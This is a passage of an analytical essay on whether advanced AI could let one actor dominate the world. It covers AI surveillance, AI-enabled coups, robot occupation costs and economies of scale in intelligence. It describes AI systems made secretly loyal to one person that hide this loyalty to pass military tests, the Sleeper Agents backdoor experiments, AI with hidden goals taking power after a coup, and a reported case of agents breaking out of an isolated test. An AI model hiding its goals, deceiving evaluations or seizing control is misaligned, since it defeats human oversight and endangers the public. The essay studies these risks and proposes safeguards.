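Everybody would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Bostrom calls it a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. The tag would continuously upload encrypted video and sound, and AI would classify what the wearer was doing. If something looked suspicious, the system would send the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" could speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. People could take the tag off only in places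 with enough other sensors. The software would blur intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors would watch the officers for abuse.

Bostrom did not estimate what this would cost, but he said that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the world could watch everybody for less than 1% of its GDP. For the 2019 population, the total would be nearly $1.1 trillion, which is under 1% of world output adjusted for price differences between countries and slightly over 1% at market exchange rates. He thought such a system might save money, since ordinary crime would nearly disappear. The $140 figure is not absurd, given that transcribing and reading a person's speech already cost less than that in 2025, but continuous video is a much larger task.

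The number of officers needed depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of eight billion people each day, and an officer spent ten minutes on each alarm, about 170,000 officers would have to work each day. That is about one for every 48,000 people, a far smaller share of the population than the Stasi had. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% every hour instead, it would need four million officers.

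In a footnote, Bostrom suggested that ordinary citizens could do some of the checking. The system would send each suspicious recording, without names, to 100 random people, and the authorities would see it only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation. If each citizen had a 5% chance of wrongly voting yes, independently of the others, the panel would pass on about 3% of innocent recordings. If an innocent recording looked a little odd and that chance rose to 15%, the panel would pass it on about 94% of the time. Adding more people would not help much, because they would all be watching the same misleading video.

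Bostrom thought that societies could drift into accepting such a system because each step would be convenient, or adopt it in a panic after some cities had been destroyed. He also admitted that it could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. But the system monitors individuals, and he did not claim that it would bring governments under control.

### Evidence from deployed systems

The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used a database of news stories to collect 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these to almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 purchases by public-security bodies from facial-recognition companies. One police contract, in Heilongjiang Province, called for a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

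One study compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, from one quarter to the next. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its police bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the following quarter. Based on the study's reported averages, this means roughly 18 extra incidents were followed by 0.7 more contracts than the usual 1.7.

Places with more unrest might differ in other ways, so the researchers also used the weather. Thunder and rain affect whether people protest but are unlikely to affect police software purchases in any other way. When the researchers counted only the unrest predicted by local weather on days with unrest elsewhere in China, the effect on purchases was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

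Weather that usually encouraged unrest did so less in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI, which suggests that the purchases worked. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect some prefectures being richer or more modern. Police forces that bought more AI also hired fewer officers afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, as one would expect if software were replacing people who did surveillance.

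The study's unrest figures come from news reports, so a system that kept protests out of the news would look like one that prevented them. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors generally did not target this kind of local news. They also say they are not claiming that China's stability rests mainly on AI. The weather method measures protests whose occurrence can depend on a thunderstorm, and these may be easier to discourage than a determined national movement.

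Another of their results bears on Caplan's dilemma, because repression helped a dictatorship keep up with its rivals, at least in this industry. Within two years of its first contract with police in a restive area, a company was producing about 49% more software, including software for commercial customers, and had become three times as likely to start exporting.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that rulers who can't identify their enemies have to keep the whole population reasonably content, for example by spending on public services. Digital surveillance identifies those enemies, so rulers can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they acquired digital surveillance systems. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, and the provision of public goods fell.

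More recently, Schneier on Security reported that China has over 600 million surveillance cameras. It also described a man whom the authorities had blacklisted for unpaid loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a junction, and an electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy. According to a report cited in the essay, the United States Department of Homeland Security is also rapidly expanding its use of facial recognition and social media monitoring.

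American agencies also buy information that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Just Security reports that branches of the American military have paid for access to a database of global internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was partly about how it may use AI on such data. This is good evidence that governments want these systems. It is much harder for reporters to find out whether the systems reduce opposition, and the Chinese studies remain the better source on that question.

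### Lie detection and persuasion

Bostrom's 2005 list includes reliable lie detection. With it, a ruler could ask his generals once a month whether they were planning a coup, rather than watch the population for signs of disloyalty. No such test exists, and the polygraph is a poor substitute. In a 2003 report, the US National Research Council imagined using it to test 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 loyal employees. The same false-alarm problem would matter less to a ruler who needed to test only twenty generals and could do without a few loyal ones.

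AI persuasion has advanced much further. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuading someone to donate is still much easier than making them love a government they hate.

Unlike cameras, persuasion can reach people in other countries. But many competing governments and dissident groups could use it too, so it would favour a single authority mainly where that authority could keep rival persuaders out. A dictatorship can do this at home but usually cannot abroad.

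### Each state watches its own people

Many governments can buy surveillance technology, so it makes many governments secure instead of one. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies. They started from a bibliography that covers government purchases of AI surveillance in 75 countries, including purchases from German and Israeli firms. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years when they had unrest at home.

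Bostrom thought that better domestic surveillance could also worsen dangerous rivalries between states, unless there were some reliable way to settle their disputes. He observed that the bloodiest wars depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people. But he thought surveillance might also make arms treaties easier to verify.

However, a supplier may be able to see what its customers see. The best-documented case is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. The American and West German intelligence services secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. Commercial data crosses borders too. Just Security notes that American special forces bought location data that came partly from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. AI has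 also made interpretation cheap, so an agency no longer needs thousands of linguists to understand what foreigners are saying.

But a state can read another country's messages without being able to govern it. The United States could read much of Iran's diplomatic traffic for years and still could not make Iran do what Washington wanted. A state can collect, store and interpret surveillance data from abroad, but it usually needs police on the spot to act on it. A supplier with access to its customers' surveillance would have an excellent spy network, which it might use for blackmail or to plan an attack, but it would need another source of power to rule them.

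Surveillance can expose rulers as well. In 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners identified the Russian security agents who had followed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny before his poisoning, largely by using phone and travel records bought on Russia's black market in leaked data. The investigators could not arrest anyone, so the state kept its most important advantage. But a secret police force is harder to run when its own agents can be traced through such records.

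### Bad data, frightened officials and hackers

A ruler who relies on surveillance also relies on the people who run it. Dictators have long had trouble getting honest reports, because subordinates are afraid to deliver bad news. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain when the true figure was about 200 million. The state took grain on the basis of the false reports, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

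Digital systems can also give a central government false information, because officials control the databases. In June 2022, people who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan tried to travel there to protest. The Covid apps on their phones turned red, which barred them from moving around. An official investigation found that local officials had given red codes to more than 1,300 depositors for reasons that had nothing to do with health. The codes were an effective way to stop a protest, but they also meant that local officials had falsified the central government's health data for their own convenience.

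A ruler with good AI could avoid some of these reports by having it search the raw recordings and summarise them for him alone. This would probably help a great deal, and it is the strongest reason to think that future dictators will be better informed than past ones. He would still depend on whoever installs and maintains the system, and on a model that may itself give wrong answers with high confidence.

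Hackers are a more serious threat, because the better a surveillance system is, the more a rival gains by breaking into it. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had penetrated several US telephone companies and copied some of the information that police had collected through court-approved wiretaps. If a state recorded everything its citizens and officials said, rivals would try hard to steal the recordings. As long as rival states exist, a government therefore has a reason not to watch its own elite too closely.

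A world government would have no foreign rivals, but insiders could still threaten it. A general who wanted to overthrow East Germany's leaders would have needed the cooperation of many of the Stasi's 91,000 employees. If AI did the surveillance, he might need only the few people who could change its instructions.

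## What changes when enforcement needs no human cooperation?

A ruler can use surveillance to identify his opponents, but he has always needed people to arrest them, and those people might refuse, take bribes or warn the suspects. A ruler whose machines did the work of soldiers, police and officials would need far fewer people on his side, and would find it easier to seize and hold power at home. Whether this favours a singleton depends on how much it helps him abroad.

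### Why rulers have needed followers

Many people help carry out an order, and any of them can obstruct it. Officials can leak, as Daniel Ellsberg did in 1971 when he gave newspapers the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War. Soldiers can refuse to fire or fail to turn up.

Whether one soldier refuses depends largely on what he expects the others to do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed participants in Ghana's coups and concluded in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination problem. He argued that most officers care more about avoiding a fight with their comrades and ending up on the winning side than about who governs. Plotters therefore try to seize a broadcasting station early and announce that they have already won, a claim that becomes true if enough officers believe it.

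Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at +10 and being on the losing side at −10, and gets an extra 4 for standing by the government, which he prefers. If he thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding, joining it is worth 20p − 10 to him and staying loyal is worth 14 − 20p. He will therefore join if he thinks the coup has a better than 60% chance, even though he dislikes it, and each officer who joins raises everybody else's estimate.

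The men who tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 ran the army, the KGB and the interior ministry, but they did not look likely to win. The evening news showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defying them while standing on a tank, and the hands of the plotters' acting president shook at a televised press conference. The coup collapsed within three days.

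Popular uprisings also depend on what soldiers do. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Members of the security forces defected in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns and about a third of the successful violent ones.

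These figures do not show how often defection caused the success, since soldiers also desert governments that are already losing. Many campaigns won without defections, through strikes, boycotts or foreign pressure. Governments have also become better at surviving these campaigns while still relying on human soldiers. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded.

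Two cases from 1989 show more clearly how enforcement depended on people. When protesters marched through Leipzig that October, the local party official Helmut Hackenberg telephoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer, and told the police to hold back. By the time Berlin called to approve his decision, the march was largely over. In Romania that December, the army did shoot protesters, but it changed sides after the defence minister died, and three days later a firing squad executed the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Machines ordered to disperse the crowds would not have waited for Berlin or changed sides after a minister's death.

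### How AI could replace the followers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways to escape this dependence in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They assume AI far more capable than that of 2025, able to surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and to control robots that can do a soldier's job.

A leader could replace people with AI systems that openly obey him. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to demand this. In one example, an army under pressure from a foreign rival trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when they conflict. He later gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

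AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. For example, the head of an AI company could replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then build the same loyalty into the next. Eventually the company's AI could end up in military robots, which would pass the army's tests because they hid their loyalty, and he could then order them to take over.

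Researchers have built small versions of parts of this. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. So investigators can sometimes detect a hidden aim if they have enough access, but a chief executive with something to hide would have reason to refuse that access.

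Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each working 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee. The people in control could use these copies to hack into an army's robots, plan a conventional coup, or design and build a private army in secret. The secret army is the least convincing of these, because the factories, metal and electricity it needs are hard to hide even if all the workers are robots.

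Open loyalty seems the most likely route because it requires neither secrecy nor a large technical lead. A popular president could simply ask for it. Machines wouldn't have to replace the whole army, either. There were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough when they could stop other units from intervening. In Singh's terms, a few thousand robots that nobody expects to change sides could convince the human units that resistance is hopeless.

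### Amodei's four tools

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a similar danger in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argued that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how cruel most people will be. He named four tools that could remove this check.

The first tool is fully autonomous weapons. Amodei imagined a swarm of "millions or billions" of armed drones, a phrase that UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* picks out as one of the essay's most troubling. Such a swarm might defeat any army and follow every citizen. Surveillance would identify the people to follow, and he thought powerful AI might get this information by breaking into any computer system in the world. Propaganda tailored to each person would reduce the number who wanted to resist. The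 last tool is strategic advice from what he called a "virtual Bismarck", after the nineteenth-century German chancellor.

Amodei wanted democracies to have some of these tools but not to use them on their own citizens. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he ruled out mass surveillance and propaganda at home entirely, and suggested new laws or even a constitutional amendment to enforce this. He found autonomous weapons and strategic AI harder to judge because democracies may need them for defence, and his main worry was that too few people would control them. He thought it legitimate to use the tools abroad, and wanted democracies to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" with them. Critics quoted by The Decoder say Anthropic stokes fear to limit competition.

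If the democracies succeeded and the autocracies fell, that would not by itself create a singleton, since the new governments could still be independent. But a state that could bring down any government it disliked, while no one could do the same to it, would be much closer to preventing challenges to its supremacy.

### From one country to the world

A coup gives its leaders control of only one country. Forethought briefly argues that very rapid AI progress might make one country dominant over all others, and that whoever had seized that country could then control the rest. This argument requires both a dominant country and a successful coup in it. The two are more likely to occur together than separately, because an AI lead large enough to overwhelm foreign armies might also let a few insiders overwhelm their own government.

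A coup could make world domination more likely by removing people who would object to it. In the late 1940s, President Truman and American voters stood in the way of a war against the Soviet Union. A dictator with a machine army would not have to worry about voters or conscripts' parents.

On the other hand, a coup could make the country lose its lead. The most advanced AI chips come largely from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines made in the Netherlands, and frightened allies might stop the supply. Some of the best engineers would probably leave. The plotters would be safest waiting until AI could replace both the foreign suppliers and the engineers, but by then other countries might have caught up.

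If one company supplied the AI for many countries' armies and had secretly made it loyal to the company's owner, the owner could take over all those countries on the same day without a war. The Crypto AG affair shows that a supplier can fool many governments at once, but a rigged cipher machine only leaks information, and governments are likely to be more careful about the loyalty of their whole army. China would not buy military AI from an American company, so the owner could take over small states this way more easily than the strongest rivals.

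A world ruler would also have to delegate. Emperors sent governors to distant provinces, and some of the governors rebelled. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman offer a technical solution in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), arguing that an AGI could preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly because its goals are digital information. The ruler could store several copies of the goals in different places, compare them regularly, and repair any copy that differed from the majority.

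If each copy independently has a 1% chance of damage between checks, the chance that at least two of three copies are damaged is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that at least three are damaged is about 0.001%. Every province could have a governor with the same goals as the ruler, and the ruler could check any governor's decisions against the stored originals.

Majority voting protects against random damage but not against a mistake in the original, which every copy would preserve. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that an institution built this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years, but they assumed it already had most of the world's economic and military power behind it. Their conclusion is about how long a singleton could last. The loyal governor matters more to how one might form, because it solves a problem that broke up many earlier empires.

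### Occupying a country of 50 million

Even a loyal governor needs troops to control a territory. A rule of thumb repeated in the US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual calls for at least 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, or at least a million for a country of 50 million people. The analyst James Quinlivan popularised the ratio in 1995, drawing partly on British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland.

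The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty across all services. Because soldiers need to rest and train between tours, an army that keeps a third of its troops in the field would need three million to occupy this one country. Occupying everywhere outside the United States, with about 7.9 billion people, would take 158 million troops in the field at any one time. The world's armed forces total fewer than 30 million.

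The ratio is only a rough guide. In *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), Jeffrey Friedman looked at 171 campaigns and found no support for a threshold at 20 per 1,000 or any other number. But even a quarter of the ratio would mean nearly 40 million troops, more than any state could raise.

Robots would change the cost of enforcement. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to own and run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. The table assumes one robot for each soldier in the old ratio, working all year.

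| Territory | Robots needed | Yearly cost at $18 an hour | Yearly cost at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of 50 million | 1 million | $158 billion | $8.8 billion |
| World outside the United States | 158 million | $25 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

If robots cost $18 an hour, occupying the world with them would take more than a fifth of its output. At $1 an hour it would take a little over 1%, which is not much more than the United States already spends on its armed forces. These figures leave out the war needed to conquer the world first. The hourly costs are also for ordinary work, not for patrolling streets where people are trying to destroy the robots, perhaps with cheap drones. No existing robot can do a soldier's job. The calculation shows only that a shortage of people, which stopped earlier conquerors, would no longer be enough to prevent a world occupation.

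Using machines would also remove some of the political limits on occupation. Soldiers' deaths turned many American voters against the wars in Vietnam and Iraq, but the loss of robots would upset few people. Robots don't get homesick, and local people can't befriend or bribe them. Their worst weakness would be one that human troops share, which is that they often couldn't tell an insurgent from a farmer, though surveillance would help. An occupier that killed the wrong people by mistake would still make enemies, and machines might repeat the same mistake in every village.

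An occupied population also has power through its labour, because the people who run power stations and harvest crops can go on strike. If the occupier's machines could do all this work too, a strike would hurt only the strikers. An occupier that wanted only the land and minerals would then have little reason to win people over, or even to keep them alive.

### Why rival states gain the same protection

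The same robots would protect every other government that had them. If every large state had them, the effect would be much like letting every government buy a perfect loyalty test. Rulers would be safe from coups, revolts and foreign-backed rebels, and borders would rarely change.

Machines would also make invasion harder, because human armies often lose by giving up and loyal machines would not. In August 2021 the Taliban captured Kabul nine days after they took their first provincial capital, although the foreign-backed Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper. Many commanders had made deals or gone home because they expected everyone else to do so, which is the same coordination problem Singh describes in coups. Invaders can also recruit local allies, as Cortés did among the Aztecs' enemies, but an invader facing loyal robots would find none and would have to destroy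 the robots one by one.

Enforcement by machine would favour a singleton mainly if one state got it years before the others, or got a much better version. States could also form a singleton by agreeing to have such machines enforce a treaty, but this would have its own difficulties.

Hacking could upset this conclusion. Forethought worries that a small group with much better cyber capabilities than anyone else could take over an army's robots, which might share the same weaknesses if AI from one company had designed most of them. A foreign state could do the same. The more a country relied on machines, the more an attacker could capture at once, so a large lead in hacking might matter more to a would-be world ruler than a large lead in robots. Governments aware of this risk would probably keep some human soldiers, or weapons that do not connect to any network, and these would be the hardest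 for a conqueror to seize.

### How far autonomous weapons have come

Weapons that fire without waiting for a person have existed for decades. Since about 1980 warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. Israel's Harpy drone, developed around the same period, circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives onto it. These weapons are useful because a missile or a radar is easy to recognise, unlike a rebel in a crowd.

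The war in Ukraine has pushed the technology much further. Most attack drones there have had human pilots, but jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres. Software now lets some drones lock onto a target the pilot has chosen and finish the attack alone. Kateryna Bondar reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Ukrainian units have also attacked positions using only remotely controlled drones and ground robots, and in 2025 one brigade claimed to have taken prisoners this way.

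American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. Language models have entered military work through analysis and planning instead. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, Anthropic's Claude was "deeply embedded" in American military systems in 2026, and the Pentagon kept using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

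By late 2026, machines could find and kill some targets with little human help, but no army was known to have replaced its infantry or police with them. To rule a town, a robot would have to search houses, settle quarrels, recognise a surrender and keep its own batteries charged. These limits matter for the argument about conquest, because a conqueror has to govern people after destroying their army. They matter less for coups, where a few armed drones around the presidential palace might be enough.

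### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over who may limit military AI reached the American courts. According to UA.News' *Anthropic asks US appeals court to reconsider case over Pentagon decision*, which relays a CNBC report, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but later talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, failed. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

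In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" clauses into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the appeal court's opinion, describes what followed. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that he accept such a clause by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

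The government had an arguable case that elected leaders, not a private contractor, should decide how to defend the country. It also said that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to its models after the military installed them, which is close to Forethought's fear of secret loyalties. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had no such access and that the government was punishing the company for its criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She noted that just before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, which made little sense if he thought the company was a saboteur. She permanently blocked the designation on 27 August.

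But the government had excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each exclusion in a separate court. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other exclusion by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November the administration opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three similar rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

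The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a small test of whether a supplier can act like a soldier who refuses an order. Anthropic could refuse, and a court protected it from some of the punishment, but the Pentagon could still buy AI from someone else. Because a single willing competitor can supply the whole army, one company's refusal doesn't constrain a government the way refusal by many soldiers does, which leaves it with nobody to send.

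### Could the enforcers fail?

A ruler who replaced his army with machines would depend on their obedience. AI agents sometimes act outside the limits their developers set. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a supposedly isolated test. A sensible dictator might therefore keep his human guards for longer than the technology required. But disobedient machines would not necessarily prevent a singleton. Forethought raises the possibility that AI systems with hidden goals could help someone carry out a coup and then take power from him. If they went on to rule the world, they would be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, just as a human ruler would.

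Identical machines also tend to fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in one day. If a ruler has 100 human units and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing an order, he will usually lose about five units and almost never lose half. If he has 100 robot units running the same software, and that software has a 5% chance of refusing, there is a 5% chance that he loses all of them and a 95% chance that he loses none. Real soldiers fall somewhere in between, since they watch one another and sometimes mutiny together. A ruler who gives many orders will eventually give one that all his robots refuse, and if this happens during a revolt, he will have no other force to send.

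A ruler could reduce the risk of a flaw shared by every system by using several kinds of software, but each kind would need its own engineers, who could conspire. Identical systems are easier for one person to control but less safe against accidents. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's matching copies have the same drawback. Their agreement proves that they are identical, so an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it in all of them.

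People would also still have to mine the copper, run the chip factories and fix the drones needed to make and maintain an automated force, and these workers could refuse, as soldiers do. Forethought answers that AI could automate this work too, so strikes would achieve nothing. This would take much longer than automating soldiers, because it means replacing a large part of the economy. A refusal to work would matter little in a coup, which might last only a few days and could use existing weapons. It would matter much more to someone trying to rule the world, since a war or an occupation uses up machines for years, and the supply chain for replacing them would run through the countries the ruler was trying to subdue.

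### Proposed safeguards

Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no company could plant a secret loyalty in the whole army. The developers whose AI is used to design the robots must be independent too, because having several manufacturers would not be enough if they all relied on the same developer. If there were only one leading AI developer, this safeguard would be impossible, and nobody outside would know enough to audit its systems. This is one reason Forethought opposes merging a country's AI companies into a single project unless other dangers make it necessary.

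Having several suppliers makes a hidden takeover by one company harder, but the Anthropic dispute shows that it also makes it easier for a government to replace any company that refuses an order. To stop a president as well as a chief executive from taking over, all the suppliers would need to have similar limits, either because the law requires them or because the companies agree not to undercut one another with weaker ones.

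Another safeguard is to train AI systems to obey the law, so that they would refuse to take part in a coup whoever gave the order. The law is clear enough in ordinary cases, but in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what is legal, an AI system would have to choose a side. A leader with good lawyers and an AI to help them could prepare a convincing justification. Forethought also notes that AI systems would usually know less about events than people do, so they would be easier to deceive. Training them to always obey the courts would let judges stage a coup instead. AI systems that follow the law would also obey a dictator who already writes the laws.

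Limits on command would be simpler to check. One limit would let each officer control only a small group of robots, so that a general could direct a large force only through human subordinates. Another would require several people to approve large operations. Suppose an order needs the consent of at least three of five officials, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing to something illegal. If they decide independently, the chance that the order goes ahead is under 1%. If the president can choose the five officials, it may be close to 100%. Armies will also dislike any procedure that slows them down, especially if a rival can use its weapons without such approval.

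Forethought adds that weapons should have a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. The switch could stop a coup, but whoever held it could also disarm the country, so a foreign enemy would try very hard to steal it.

Most of these measures restrain a government at home. The most direct one, which Forethought offers tentatively, would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens and leave any domestic rebellion to human soldiers. It would still allow the weapons to fight abroad, so a state could follow the rule, remain a democracy, and use them to conquer every other country.

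## Does intelligence have economies of scale that favour a single operator?

A state with robot soldiers could conquer its neighbours mainly if they had no such robots, or much worse ones. That requires a large, lasting lead in AI. Some writers expect such a lead to arise by itself, because they think intelligence has economies of scale. The largest operator of AI could then keep reinvesting its savings in growth, and might end up with no rivals.

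The case for economies of scale in intelligence is based on four separate effects. Training a model is a one-off cost that its owner can spread over any number of copies. Extra computing power may improve the quality of thinking as well as the quantity. Copies of one model may coordinate more easily than people do. And AI that does AI research may produce better AI, which then does the research better still. The fourth effect has received the most attention because it might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

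### One training run, many copies

A developer pays once to train a model, then pays only for the chips and electricity to run it. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving one customer for a year costs $50. A company with 10 million customers must collect $150 from each to cover its costs, but a company with 100 million must collect only $60. Anton Korinek, an economist, and Jai Vipra, a technology policy researcher, argued in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that costs like these, together with the savings from using one model in many products, push the market towards concentration. If the effect is strong enough, the market becomes a natural monopoly, which one company can supply more cheaply than two could. Korinek and Vipra also described competition among the leading developers as fierce.

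But the saving from having only one supplier shrinks as the market grows. Two companies with 50 million customers each would need $70 per customer, only $10 more than a monopolist, and plenty of people would pay $10 for a choice. Fixed costs remain a serious barrier only if training budgets grow along with the market, and so far they have grown very fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has risen four to five times a year since 2010. If budgets keep pace with the market, it will keep out small companies but can still support a few large ones, as the market for passenger jets does.

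Even a complete monopoly on advanced AI would not be enough to create a singleton. The owner would also need some way to stop a government from regulating or seizing the AI. Many water companies are monopolies, for example, but governments set their prices.

Copies also need hardware to run on. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that the hardware used to train a leading model could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. A developer that has just trained a model can therefore immediately run far more copies than a thief who has the same file but only a small data centre.

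### What more hardware buys

An operator with more hardware can run more copies of a model or train a better one. Cunningham and colleagues measured the gains from training with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They found that a model's score rises by about 15 points when its effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) rises tenfold.

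Each 15 points therefore requires ten times the resources of the previous 15. Whether returns diminish steeply depends on how useful each point is. Cunningham and colleagues converted some 2023 estimates of the trade-off between training and running models to this scale. On those estimates, one extra point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of a model. Fifteen points would be worth as much as running about 9 to 90 times as many copies.

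Doubling the hardware for both training and running would multiply the useful work by four to eight, so output would grow as somewhere between the square and the cube of hardware. A power with 40 units of hardware would produce more than two powers with 30 units each combined only if the exponent is above about 2.4, which is within this range. The estimates are too rough to show whether the true exponent is above 2.4, since they combine two old studies of different tasks. They also assume that a job can always use more copies, but many jobs have steps that can't start until others finish.

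A bigger operator would have this advantage even if everybody used the same algorithms, and better algorithms may add to it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that algorithms for pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale.

In one extreme illustration, capability equals hardware multiplied by the smaller of hardware and algorithm quality. An operator with 10 units of hardware and an algorithm of quality 10 has a capability of 100. A rival that steals the algorithm but has only 5 units of hardware reaches 25, so half the hardware gives a quarter of the capability.

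### Do copies work together better than people?

Large organisations waste effort because managers hear a filtered account of what their staff are doing and departments fight over budgets. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm stops growing when organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside. If AI made internal organisation much cheaper, firms could become much larger, and in the extreme one firm might absorb the others.

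Copies of one model start with the same knowledge. One copy can give another its complete working notes, and a developer can train what one copy has learned into all of them. In a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined a company copying its chief executive thousands of times, so that the same mind could supervise every team closely.

Some disadvantages of size would remain. Ten workers who all consult one another form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Copies still have to read each other's messages, which uses computing power. They also share blind spots, and a firm that had absorbed all its competitors could no longer learn better methods from them.

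Coase's argument also implies that if AI makes it cheaper to find suppliers, write contracts and check that they are kept, firms have less reason to do everything themselves, and small firms can cooperate more easily. Whether AI leads to larger organisations depends on whether it reduces the cost of coordinating work within firms more than the cost of contracting between them, and there is little evidence on this so far.

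### How research could feed on itself

Eth and Davidson explain the feedback with a toy model. One AI researcher fits on the available hardware and writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can hold two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress continues but keeps slowing, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

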